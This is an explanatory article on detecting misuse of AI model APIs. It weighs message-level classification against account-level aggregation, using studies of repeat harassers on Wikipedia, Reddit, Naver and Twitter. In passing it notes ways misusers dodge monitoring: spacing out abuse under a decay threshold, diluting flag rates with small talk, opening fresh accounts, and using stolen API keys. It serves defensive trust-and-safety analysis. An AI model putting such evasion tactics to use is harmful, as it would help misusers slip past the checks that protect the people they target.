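# Judging messages or judging accounts: what research on repeat harassers tells us about detecting misuse of AI model APIs

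## Background: what a message, an account and a user are

Abuse detection is the search for the few messages that break an online service's rules. A service can judge each message by itself (message-level detection) or combine signals from many of an account's messages into a single judgement about that account (account-level aggregation). Social media companies and companies that sell access to AI models do both. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mentions flags on both accounts and conversations in *Our commitment to community safety*.

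Suppose a forum member writes "You are an idiot" under someone else's comment. The words themselves are offensive, the target can read them, and the author's username appears beside them. Now suppose someone asks a writing app for a web page that looks like a bank's log-in screen. The app forwards the request to an AI company through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The request insults nobody. The page may be for a fraud or for a staff course on spotting fraud, and any victim would be a stranger who never sees the request. The AI company may see only that the request came from the firm that built the app, which also sends requests from thousands of other people.

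The usual definitions differ in the same way. *Tackling Online Abuse*, a survey of detection methods by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), defines abuse as an expression meant to denigrate or offend a person or group. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Both definitions include intent, which is usually clear from the wording of an insult but may not be clear from a request for a web page.

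### From a text to a flag

A classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. One of the best known is Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. In an example from Perspective's documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion thread, "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would find it toxic.

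The operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it as possibly breaking the rules. In the same thread, a developer of a similar tool suggests starting at 0.7 and adds that the right value depends on which errors the operator can tolerate. The insult would be flagged at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

AI companies use the same method with more categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a classifier that scores each text or image in thirteen categories. These include harassment and "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". In the guide's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

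A Perspective score estimates how many readers would object to a message, and an OpenAI score is the model's confidence that a category applies. Neither measures how bad the content is, so the scores of ten mild insults can add up to more than the score of one death threat. Mishra and colleagues point out that most abuse datasets have only yes-or-no or similar labels, so classifiers trained on them don't learn to distinguish degrees of severity.

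A flagged message may not violate any rule. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions, and notes that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, advised against using its tool for automated moderation because the models made too many errors. OpenAI also keeps upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration, so a long account record can mix scores that are not comparable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day.

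### Precision, recall, false-positive rate and base rate

Take an invented service that carries 10,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all messages that are abusive: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
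- Recall is the share of real violations that get flagged: 80 in 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that get flagged: 198 in 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are violations: 80 in 278, or about 29%.

When abusive messages are rare, a classifier that catches four in five of them and wrongly flags only one harmless message in fifty will still be wrong in most of its flags. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b (the share of messages that are abusive), precision, the share of flags that are correct, equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). This classifier's precision would be about 82% if one message in ten were abusive, but only about 4% if one in a thousand were.

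Low base rates are realistic. In three harassment datasets that Mishra and colleagues list, the share of harassing posts was 0.87% on the gaming site Kongregate, 1.4% on the technology forum Slashdot and 3.3% on MySpace. Other datasets contain far more offensive posts because of how researchers collected them. In one set of about 25,000 tweets, 76% were offensive but not racist, because the researchers had searched for abusive words. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a detector would produce on a live service.

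All four measures also work for larger units, such as conversations or accounts, but a value measured for one unit does not apply to another. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies them to whole sequences, including multi-turn conversations with a chatbot. It calls recall "power" and the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate". It also measures detection delay, the average fraction of a sequence that passes before a correct alarm. Delay is important for account-level aggregation, which has to wait until there are several messages to combine.

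### Ways to add up an account's messages

The simplest method is to count flags. Google's *Build Your Own AI Moderator Bot for Discord with the Perspective API*, a tutorial for people who run groups on the chat service Discord, sets KICK_THRESHOLD, the limit on a member's misbehaviour before removal, to 4. Counts are easy to explain, but they penalise active users. With the invented classifier above, someone who sends 200 harmless messages gets four flags on average.

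The flag rate, which is the share of an account's messages that are flagged, corrects for this. Mishra and colleagues describe a study of a Greek news portal that sorted commenters by their share of abusive comments. It labelled users with more than ten comments "red" if at least 66% of their comments were abusive, "yellow" if between 33% and 66% were, and "green" if less than 33% were. It labelled users with fewer than ten comments "unknown", because a rate based on so few comments is unreliable.

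Rates have the opposite weakness to counts, since an offender can lower them by adding small talk. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform popular with children, says this is why Sentinel, its system for detecting the grooming of children, doesn't simply average a user's scores. Sentinel compares each chat message with two collections of examples, one from ordinary users and one from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children. A message closer to the harmful collection gets a higher risk score. The system then measures the skewness of the user's scores, which is high when most scores are ordinary and a few are extremely high. A user with hundreds of routine messages and a handful of very suspicious ones has an unremarkable average but a strong skew. Roblox says measuring skewness also avoids false alarms about people who just chat a lot.

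Roblox gives the example of the question "Where are you from?", which resembles the start of many grooming conversations but is usually innocent. Only a continuing pattern of such messages leads to a human review. According to InfoQ (2025), the engineers put recall ahead of precision and use Sentinel to generate candidates for closer investigation. Trained analysts then decide. In the first half of 2025, the system helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases. This is good evidence that weak signals can be useful in combination, but the figure doesn't show how many harmless users the analysts also had to look at.

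A third method gives old behaviour less weight. ROOST, a group that shares open-source safety tools, describes Sentinel as adding up weak signals over a rolling window of a user's recent messages, so that older ones drop out. A smoother version multiplies the running total by a number k, below 1, at each step and then adds the new score. If k is 0.9 and the step is a day, a flag loses half its weight in about a week. Three flags in an afternoon then push the total far higher than three spread over a year. The operator has to choose k, and an offender who learns it can space out their abuse to keep the total under the limit.

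*Let Them Steal* (2026) tests a suspicion score that builds up over a session, meant to catch people who try to copy an AI model by sending it many questions. It argues that tests on single queries may understate the risk of false alarms for heavy but harmless users. In its simulations, the alarm went off at a score of 0.6, and no harmless profile triggered it. But the 95th percentile score was 0.57 among simulated students asking revision questions in quick succession. That margin is thin, and real students may behave less predictably.

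Finally, a person or a model can look at the whole history. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, does this. A request to click a button on a website could come from a software tester or from a click farm, a business that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a score for that single request can't distinguish the two. So a model summarises each exchange, then condenses the summaries for each user into a report for human reviewers. This can reveal harm that exists only in the pattern of exchanges, which a sum of low scores would miss. It also means that a person or a model reviews everything a customer has done.

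### Who stands behind an API request

All these methods require an account whose activity can be added up. On social media, people can share an account or hold several, but an account usually represents one person, so a platform can treat the account's record as that person's. Roblox, for example, told the state of California that it considers a user's history and may increase the penalty for repeated violations.

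An API request passes through more hands:

| Identity | What it stands for | Why it may not match one person |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The human who typed the request or started the program | The AI provider may have no direct contact with them |
| End user | A log-in or session inside an app | One person can have several |
| API key | A secret code that authorises requests | One key can serve every user of an app, and thieves can use it |
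| Project | A part of the customer's work, with its own keys and limits | It can have many members, or none who typed the request |
| Customer organisation | The holder of the provider's account | It can be one hobbyist or a company with a million users |

According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, one organisation can create up to 2,000 projects by default, each with its own members and keys. A project can also have service accounts, which represent a system rather than a person. Anthropic has a similar structure, with workspaces instead of projects. Some apps add another layer by sending their requests through a gateway such as Vercel's *AI Gateway*, which forwards requests to several AI providers.

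The person using an API key may not be its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI API keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Counting flags by key during those weeks would have attributed the criminals' misuse to the victim of the theft.

OpenAI's partial remedy is the safety identifier, a label that an app can attach to each request to mark which end user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a hash of the username or e-mail address, a scrambled string that stays the same for each user without revealing the name. Apps can use a session number for people who have not logged in. The labels are optional, and they do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions unless the app sends them again. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can respond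 to suspicious activity by cutting off a single end user's access if the app supplies identifiers, or the entire organisation's if it does not.

Without such labels, adding up an app's flags is misleading. The count grows with the app's audience, so a harmless app with a million users can look like a repeat offender. Dividing by the number of messages hides one dangerous user among the rest. Forum moderators rarely have either problem, because they can count flags separately for each username.

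### The two claims under test

The case for monitoring by account rests on two claims from research on social media. The first is that a small number of accounts produce a large share of abuse. The second is that a classifier is more accurate when it has data on the author's past behavior as well as the text of the message. Mishra and colleagues conclude from the studies they survey that information about users "significantly" improves on the best text-based methods.

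The claims are separate, and the harassment research supports monitoring API accounts only if both hold for API misuse. If many accounts each sent one bad request, there would be almost no history to add up for any of them. If misuse were concentrated in a few accounts but each bad request were obvious on its own, message-level detection would already find the worst accounts, and their history would help only in choosing a penalty. Concentration can also mislead, because the busiest accounts send a large share of all messages, including harmless ones.

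There is some reason for caution at the outset. One early research group, which Mishra and colleagues quote, defined harassment as "systematic efforts by a user to belittle the contributions of other users". Repetition by one user is part of that definition, so it would be odd if the user's record did not matter. The definition of misuse from Shah and colleagues contains nothing of the sort, although they do suggest restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. Three differences deserve particular attention:

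- **Who suffers the harm, and whether they can report it.** The target of an insult can read it and complain, which gives a platform both a warning and labelled examples. The French retail chain that the criminals broke into with the stolen key could not see the requests to Claude, let alone report them. AI providers have to find much of the misuse themselves, and it is harder for them to learn what they missed.
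- **How often someone must repeat an offence to do harm.** Harassment often wears its target down through repetition. A click farm is more extreme still, since one click does nothing. But a single good answer to a question about a biological weapon might be enough, and a system that waits for a fourth flag would then act too late. OpenAI's *Safety checks* names risky biology and chemistry activity as grounds for blocking an end user.
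- **How cheap a new account is.** A record is useful only while its owner keeps the account. OpenAI reminds app developers that its blocks work only if blocked users cannot simply open a new account, which depends on the app's own sign-up rules. For its direct customers, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* can require a government ID and a selfie before they use certain models or features, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. A new start may therefore take a second passport or only a second e-mail address, depending on the app and the model.

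## Wikipedia, Reddit and Naver: how much abuse comes from a few accounts

Concentration, the share of all abuse that comes from the most abusive accounts, is hard to measure in a small sample. Someone who posts one insult a month looks like a one-time offender in a week's data. Researchers need messages collected over a long period, a record of which account wrote each one, and a classifier to identify abuse, because nobody can read millions of comments by hand. Three large studies meet these conditions, covering the English Wikipedia, Reddit, and the comments under news stories on Naver, South Korea's dominant news portal.

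### Wikipedia: 34 heavy attackers and 9,000 light ones

Each Wikipedia article and user page has a talk page, where editors discuss changes and sometimes attack each other. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) had at least ten crowd workers judge each of about 116,000 talk page comments, then trained a classifier on the answers. The classifier used only the text of a comment and nothing about its author. In a test on 8,000 comments, it predicted the majority view of ten crowd workers better than three other crowd workers did.

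The researchers then ran the classifier on 2.2 million comments from 2015, leaving out bots and routine notices. They chose a threshold at which wrong flags and missed attacks are equal in number, so the total number of flags is about right even though some are on the wrong comments. At that threshold, precision and recall were both 63% and the false-positive rate was 0.34%. The classifier flagged about 0.8% of the comments as personal attacks.

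Almost 80% of the attacks came from over 9,000 users who wrote fewer than five each. Another 34 users wrote more than 20 each and accounted for almost 9%. The published totals imply roughly 17,000 attacks in all, so the 34 users averaged about 45 each and the 9,000 averaged about one and a half.

On Wikipedia, 34 of the 227,000 accounts (0.015%) wrote 9% of the attacks, about 600 times their share of accounts. This is evidence that abuse is concentrated, but blocking all 34 at the start of the year would have left more than 90% of the attacks. Wulczyn and colleagues emphasize this remainder and conclude that most attacks are "not the result of a few malicious users". They add that moderating the few frequent attackers would still bring significant progress.

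The figures on activity are less favorable to account-level aggregation. Users with more than 100 comments in the year wrote over 60% of all comments but only 30% of the attacks, so their attack rate was about half the average. Almost half of the attacks came from users with fewer than five comments. A monitor that waits for an account to build up a history would have had almost no data on those users.

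Some of these newcomers may have commented before from a different IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Wikipedia lets people comment without registering and lists them by that address. Unregistered users attacked in 3.1% of their comments, against 0.5% for registered users, and wrote about a third of all attacks. An attacker whose address changes is counted as several people with few attacks each, which makes attacks look less concentrated than they are. Several people sharing one address have the opposite effect.

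The top group would probably be larger on a site with no moderators, because blocks stop some persistent attackers before they reach 20 attacks. Within a week, 11.3% of the flagged attacks led to a warning or a block, and the chance of either rose with the number of attacks a user had made.

Attacks also clustered in particular discussions. On the same page, 15.6% of the comments immediately before or after an attack were also attacks, compared with 0.7% of those next to harmless comments. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that one attack may trigger another. If so, a moderator could learn a good deal from how the conversation is going, even when the commenter has no history.

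### Reddit: a million accounts and a third of all comments

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They used Perspective's severe-toxicity model to score the English comments of 15 to 300 characters, leaving out adult-only communities, where the classifier often mistook consensual sexual talk for abuse.

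By their definition, an account is abusive if it posted even one comment with a score above 0.9, and a comment is toxic if it scored above 0.8 and came from an abusive account. This gave 929,000 abusive accounts (3.1% of all accounts that commented) and 14 million toxic comments (0.8% of all comments).

The strict first step keeps out many innocent accounts, but it also misses most offenders. On a set of comments rated by crowd workers, a threshold of 0.9 gave a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.02. Since F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, these scores imply a recall of about 1%, meaning the test caught only about 1% of the comments that raters found at least moderately toxic. An account with a long record of ordinary rudeness could easily fall outside the 3.1%.

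The abusive accounts posted 559 million comments in total, a third of all Reddit comments in the period. Banning them all would have removed about 39 other comments for each toxic one, which is why Kumar and colleagues call mass bans untenable.

The researchers sorted the abusive accounts into three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of accounts | Share of toxic comments | Median number of comments | Median share of comments that were toxic |
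|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional abusers | 71.7% | 71% | 521 | 2.4% |
| Moderate abusers | 24.1% | 26% | 144 | 7.2% |
| Serial abusers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 25 | 18% |

The Reddit clusters do not show that occasional offenders write most of the abuse or that serial offenders hardly matter, though their names can suggest this. The algorithm grouped accounts by four rates, not by their number of toxic comments. The rates included the share of an account's comments that were toxic and the share of its communities where it had posted something toxic. Multiplying the medians gives about 12 toxic comments for a typical occasional abuser and only four or five for a typical serial abuser. But someone with 5,000 comments, 120 of them toxic, also has the 2.4% rate that is typical of the occasional cluster.

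Each cluster's share of the abuse is also nearly the same as its share of the accounts, so the clusters show very little about how concentrated the abuse is. They cover only 489,000 accounts, because the other 47% had not posted in communities where toxicity was stable enough to use as a baseline. The percentages add up to 100%, so they can only be shares of the toxic comments from the clustered accounts, although Kumar and colleagues describe them as shares of all toxic comments on Reddit.

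Two other figures in the paper are more useful here because they are counts. First, 16,000 accounts, about 0.05% of all commenters, posted at least 100 toxic comments each. Together they wrote at least 1.6 million of the 14 million toxic comments, or 11%. Second, the median abusive account posted six toxic comments, so the accounts with fewer than 100 must have written at least 3.2 million between them. The share written by the 16,000 accounts is therefore between 11% and about 77%, and the published numbers do not narrow that range any further.

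An appendix counts only the comments that scored above 0.9. About 84,000 accounts posted five or more of these, so together they wrote at least 420,000 of the 1.7 million, or about a quarter. About 600,000 accounts, nearly two-thirds of the abusive ones, posted exactly one. On Wikipedia, users with five or more attacks wrote a little over a fifth of all attacks. The two results are fairly close for such different sites, although the Reddit figure is a minimum and covers a period six months longer.

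Most people with a record of abuse on Reddit had spread it over many strangers rather than repeatedly harassing the same person. Isolated incidents between two accounts made up 95.6% of toxic replies. Among the 1.6 million accounts that received a toxic reply, 7.2% received more than one from the same abuser, and in about 5,700 cases the abuser followed the target across communities.

### The same score from two kinds of account

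To justify their lower threshold of 0.8, Kumar and colleagues tested whether a score means the same thing whoever wrote the comment. At each threshold they drew 200 comments from abusive accounts and 200 from other accounts, and two expert raters judged whether each one was really toxic. The table gives the precision, the share of comments that the raters confirmed:

| Threshold | Accounts with no comment above 0.9 | Accounts with at least one comment above 0.9 |
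|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 72% |
| 0.9 | no such comments | 79% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a flag was right almost three times in four if the account had one very toxic comment, and less than one time in three otherwise. The odds that a flagged comment was truly toxic were therefore about six times as high for the first group. With samples of 200, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. The likely reason is that people who have never written anything very toxic write fewer toxic comments of any kind (a lower base rate), so harmless comments make up more of their flags.

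This is the best support for account-level aggregation in the three studies, but the comparison is partly circular because the classifier's scores determine which accounts count as abusive. Any account with a comment scoring above 0.9 is abusive by definition, so the abusive sample at 0.8 includes some easy cases that the other sample cannot. These cases explain little of the gap, however. Only 1.7 million of the 14 million toxic comments scored above 0.9, and if the sample had the same mix, excluding them would lower the precision for abusive accounts from 72% to about 71%.

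A bigger problem is that an account counted as abusive if it wrote a very toxic comment at any point in the 18 months, even after the comment being tested. A live system would have only the account's earlier comments, and a new account has none, so the gain would be smaller than the table suggests. Tests of classifiers that use an author's earlier posts are more realistic.

In the appendix, Kumar and colleagues checked whether it would help to require more than one very toxic comment before calling an account abusive. A rater judged very toxic comments from accounts that had posted at least one, two, three, four or five such comments, and confirmed 71%, 68%, 68%, 70% and 66% of them, respectively. A longer record did not make a flag more reliable. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single rater, and it covers only comments with extreme scores, where an account's record had less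 to add. Still, it suggests that most of the information about an account may come from its first very toxic comment.

### Naver: heavy commenters are more hostile

Naver carries stories from many Korean news outlets and lets readers comment on all of them with one account. For *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) collected 260 million comments by 6.2 million users on the portal's most-read stories from 2008 to 2020. They ranked users by number of comments and took a random 1% of the comments from three groups. A Korean-language classifier sorted these comments into civil, uncivil (rude language or personal attacks) and hateful (attacks on groups such as women or religious minorities).

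The most active 10% of users wrote 50.11% of all comments, while the least active half wrote 14.99%. The most active users were also the most hostile:

| Users, by number of comments | Uncivil | Hateful | Hostile in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 33.2% | 5.8% | 39.0% |
| Top 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 11.6% | 55.8% |
| Top 1% | 44.8% | 15.2% | 60.0% |

The measured level of hostility depends a lot on the classifier. With four other models, the hostile share ranged from 30% to 37% for the least active users and from 49% to 55% for the top 1%. The gap between the groups appeared with every model. But all the models were trained on a dataset that was about half hostile, which may make them label too many everyday comments as hostile.

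The most active 10% of users wrote an estimated 52% to 61% of the hostile comments. Kim and Noh do not report this share. The estimate is based on their figures and assumes that the users in the middle, whose comments they did not classify, were at least as hostile as the lightest users and at most as hostile as those just below the top 1%. If everyone had been equally hostile, the top 10% would have written 50%, so their extra hostility adds 2 to 11 percentage points and the rest of their share is due to how much they write. The same calculation for hateful comments gives 53% to 73%, so the worse kind of abuse may be more concentrated.

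The paper's main measures of inequality cover all comments, abusive or not. The Gini index is 0 if everyone posts equally often and approaches 1 if one person posts everything. The Palma index divides the number of comments from the most active 10% of commenters by the number from the least active 40%. Both were higher in politics and before presidential elections, which shows that a few people dominated those discussions, but they may not have written most of the abuse.

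*A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* (2023) uses the Gini index differently, applying it to the toxicity scores of a single profile's tweets. A high value there means that the author is sometimes toxic and sometimes not. It doesn't measure how abuse is divided between authors.

### Few accounts offend, or few offenders cause most of it

Most people think online abusers are far more common than the Reddit data suggest. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, ran three surveys with 1,090 Americans in total. Everyone except a control group in the third survey read about the Reddit study and guessed what share of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. The average guess across the surveys was 41%, while the measured share was 3.1%. In one of the surveys, participants also sorted 20 real comments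 into toxic and non-toxic, and they did it well, so they had not misunderstood the term.

Lee and colleagues go on to say that a small, prolific group produces most harmful content, but the 3.1% figure from the Reddit study does not show this. Those accounts wrote all of the toxic comments because the group was defined as every account that had written at least one. If each of the 929,000 accounts had written exactly 15 toxic comments, the figure would still be 3.1%, and there would be no core of heavy offenders to remove. The paper also notes that the group produced a third of Reddit's content, but 97% of that content was not toxic. Another study it cites found that 1% of Reddit communities started 74% of the conflicts between communities. A community can have thousands of members, so that figure does not show how many people were responsible.

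The 3.1% itself depends on where the line is. Lee and colleagues re-analysed the Reddit data with lower thresholds:

| An account counts if it has a comment scoring above | Share of Reddit accounts |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

The public's guess was too high at every threshold, but at the lowest it was too high by only about a quarter, rather than by a factor of 13. None of these figures can be taken as the true one. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds accounts with no comment above 0.9, and the raters confirmed only 29% of flags on such accounts, so many of them are probably innocent. But a threshold of 0.9 misses nearly all milder abuse. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross community redditors*, which also studied Reddit, found that 13.28% of the users who commented had posted toxic comments.

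Offenders looked even more common on Twitter. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) studied 58.5 million tweets by 4.4 million users in conversations around major news outlets and candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. More than 40% of users had posted at least one toxic tweet, based on Perspective's general toxicity score with a threshold of 0.531. Political arguments attract more abuse than most conversations, and some of these tweets will have been wrongly flagged. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) likewise concludes that removing toxic tweets would affect more than a small fringe of Twitter's users.

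Saveski and colleagues also measured concentration directly by grouping users by number of toxic tweets, with each group covering a wider range than the one before. Moderately toxic users wrote the largest share, and the biggest of these groups each accounted for 15% to 18% of all toxic tweets. They conclude that toxicity was spread across many low to moderately toxic users and did not come mainly from a few very toxic ones.

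### How volume creates concentration

When a few accounts write a large share of all comments, they will also write a large share of the abuse, even if they are no more abusive than anyone else. On Wikipedia, registered users attacked in 0.5% of their comments. At that rate, an editor who posts 4,000 comments a year, or 11 a day, will write 20 attacks. One more attack would put that editor in the group of 34, along with people who came to Wikipedia to pick fights.

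Classifier errors add to the effect. At the average false-positive rate of 0.34%, someone with 4,000 harmless comments would get about 14 wrong flags. The rate is probably lower for registered editors, who attack less, and the flags on their comments matched the crowd workers' judgements well overall. But the errors are not spread evenly, because the classifier will repeatedly flag harmless comments by an editor who swears a lot or often quotes other people's insults while settling disputes.

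Comment volume is unlikely to explain all 34 users' attack counts. They averaged about 45 attacks each, so if 0.5% of their comments were attacks, they would have had to average 9,000 comments a year, or about 25 a day. Very active editors were also less aggressive than most. Some of the 34 were probably just prolific, and others unusually aggressive. Dividing each user's attacks by their comments would show which were which, but the published figures include only the attacks.

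On Reddit, Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between how much an account posted and how toxic it was, and they conclude that toxic behaviour is not simply a product of heavy use. This is a good reason not to treat heavy users as suspects, but volume still affects counts. If heavy and light users post toxic comments at the same rate, as the near-zero correlation suggests, someone who writes ten times as much will write ten times as many toxic comments. Differences in activity alone would then concentrate abuse in the most active accounts.

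How much an account posts also affects whether it gets labeled abusive. The abusive accounts on Reddit averaged about 600 comments, and the others about 39. Around 0.09% of all comments scored above 0.9 for toxicity. If every comment had that same chance, an account with 600 comments would have a 42% chance of at least one such comment, and an account with 39 would have a 3.5% chance. Real people differ in temperament, but a rule that permanently labels an account abusive after one such comment will label a large share of a site's most active users, even if they are no ruder than anyone else.

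The relation between activity and hostility differs by site. Heavy users were more hostile than light users on Naver and less hostile on Wikipedia. On Twitter, moderately active users had the highest rate of toxic tweets, and the most active had a lower rate than the least active. A company that runs a different kind of service can't assume any of these patterns, so it has to measure both the count and the rate of abuse for its own accounts.

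### How far the claim holds on social media

The table puts the counts side by side. Several of the shares are estimates from the published totals.

| Source | Group | Share of accounts | Share of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues, Wikipedia | More than 20 attacks | 0.015% | Almost 9% |
| Wulczyn and colleagues, Wikipedia | Five or more attacks | At most about 0.2% | A little over 20% |
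| Kumar and colleagues, Reddit | At least 100 toxic comments | 0.05% | 11% to 77% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Reddit | Five or more very toxic comments | 0.3% | At least 25% of very toxic comments |
| Kim and Noh, Naver | Most active users | 10% | 52% to 61% of hostile comments |

A few accounts write far more than their share of the abuse on all three sites. The stronger claim that a few accounts write most of it is false on Wikipedia and unsupported on Twitter, and the published figures for Reddit don't settle it. The Naver result comes closest to supporting it, but there the "few" are 600,000 people, who also write about half of the harmless comments.

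For all of these shares, the researchers also picked out the worst accounts after the period had ended, when their totals were known. Some accounts reach the top through one bad week and then calm down, so the same accounts would usually have a smaller share of the next year's abuse. On Reddit, 88.2% of abusive accounts that commented every week showed no upward or downward trend in toxicity, which is some evidence that behaviour lasts. But an account without a trend can still be erratic, and people who comment every week have the longest records.

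Moderators could prevent roughly a tenth of the abuse with little effort by dealing with 34 people on Wikipedia or 16,000 on Reddit, and perhaps much more than a tenth on Reddit. Most of Wikipedia's other attacks came from people who made only one or two, so the site still needs to judge each comment as it arrives to catch those attacks.

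## Twitter and news comments: does an author's history improve detection

In the Reddit comparison, accounts were judged partly by comments they posted later, but a fair test of whether history improves detection uses only information available when a message arrives. Researchers usually train one classifier on the text of messages and another on the text plus information about the authors, then compare the two on messages not in the training data. The result depends heavily on whether the people who wrote the test messages also wrote some of the training messages.

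### Four ways to use an author's history

The simplest way to use an author's history is to count how often their past comments were rejected. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings*, using comments from Gazzetta, the Greek sports portal whose commenters they sorted into red, yellow and green groups. They trained their models on about 1.45 million comments that moderators had accepted or rejected, then tested them on 29,700 comments from the following weeks. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen rejected comment above a randomly chosen accepted one, which is 50% for guessing. The author's past rejection rate alone gave an AUC of 68.6%, compared with 79.2% for the comment's text alone.

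They then combined the two by having the model learn a number for each user, called a bias, and add it to the score from the text. If moderators have often rejected a user's comments, the number is high, and the model rejects the next one on less evidence from the text. This raised the AUC to 80.5%. The best version learned a vector of 300 numbers for each user and reached 80.7%.

In Pavlopoulos and colleagues' model, a user's vector can't express anything that a single bias can't, although they suggest that the vectors capture more than a rejection rate. The model multiplies the vector's 300 numbers by weights that are the same for every user, then adds the results to the text score as one number. Both versions therefore give each user a personal threshold, and the small difference between them must come from the training process.

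A personal threshold helps most with ambiguous comments. One rejected comment contained only the opening words of an abusive football slogan. The text-only model gave it a 34% chance of rejection, but the model with user vectors gave it 72%, because moderators had rejected most of the author's earlier comments. For a harmless remark about "the filth of Greek soccer", the author's good record lowered the chance from 57% to 15%.

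The same method penalizes newcomers. All users with ten or fewer comments in the training data were assigned the same bias. These users wrote 13% of the test comments. Their bias was 0.31, close to the red group's average of 0.39 and well above the green group's −0.18, so a newcomer's comment had about 1.6 times the odds of rejection that the same comment would have had from a typical green user.

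A classifier can also use an author's other posts directly. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, turned the words of each author's latest 20 tweets into vectors, averaged them, and attached the average to the vector for the tweet being classified. The average reflects an author's usual topics and vocabulary, even if nobody has labelled their tweets.

The fourth method needs no past posts by the author. In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues mapped which of 1,836 Twitter users followed each other and gave each user a vector based on their position in that network. The idea is that people who post hateful messages tend to follow one another. In *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018), Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues found a similar pattern in retweets, with hateful users 71 times more likely than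 others to retweet hateful users. Simpler facts about accounts are less useful. *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection* found no correlation between hateful text and the characteristics of its authors. Adding those characteristics to a classifier brought only slight gains, most consistently from network features.

More recent work gives the author's history to a language model. Kapil and Ekbal (2024), in *A Unified Multi-Task Learning Architecture for Hate Detection Leveraging User-Based Information*, ran up to 200 past tweets per author through BERT, a language model from 2018, and combined the output with the tweet being classified. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) covers comments in Indian languages. It uses each user's history to estimate their leaning towards abusive content, and reports better results on two datasets.

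Most of these papers report F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Source | Information about the author | Measure | Text alone | Text and author | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | One bias per user | AUC | 79.2 | 80.5 | 1.3 |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | One vector per user | AUC | 79.2 | 80.7 | 1.5 |
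| Mishra and colleagues | Follower network | F1 on sexist tweets | 72.1 | 82.5 | 10.4 |
| Chaudhry and Lease | Latest 20 tweets | F1 on sexist tweets | 70.7 | 81.9 | 11.2 |
| Kapil and Ekbal | Up to 200 past tweets | Macro-F1, three datasets | 72.6, 97.9, 89.3 | 73.1, 98.1, 90.5 | 0.2 to 1.1 |

The two large gains come from the same collection of tweets, and that collection has a serious flaw.

### Two people who dominate a dataset

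Waseem and Hovy published about 16,000 tweets in 2016, each labelled racist, sexist or neither. Their collection became one of the most widely used datasets for hate speech detection, and by 2018 some papers reported F1 scores of 93% or 94% on it. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that one user had written 96% of the racist tweets and another had written 44% of the sexist ones.

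Klubička and Fernández (2018) had already found much the same in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*. One person had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets still online when they checked. Two people had written 73% of the sexist tweets.

Waseem and Hovy searched for a short list of terms and picked out some prolific users from the results, so the concentration of hate speech among a few users in their data may be largely a product of how they searched. It is not evidence that a few people write most of the hate speech on Twitter.

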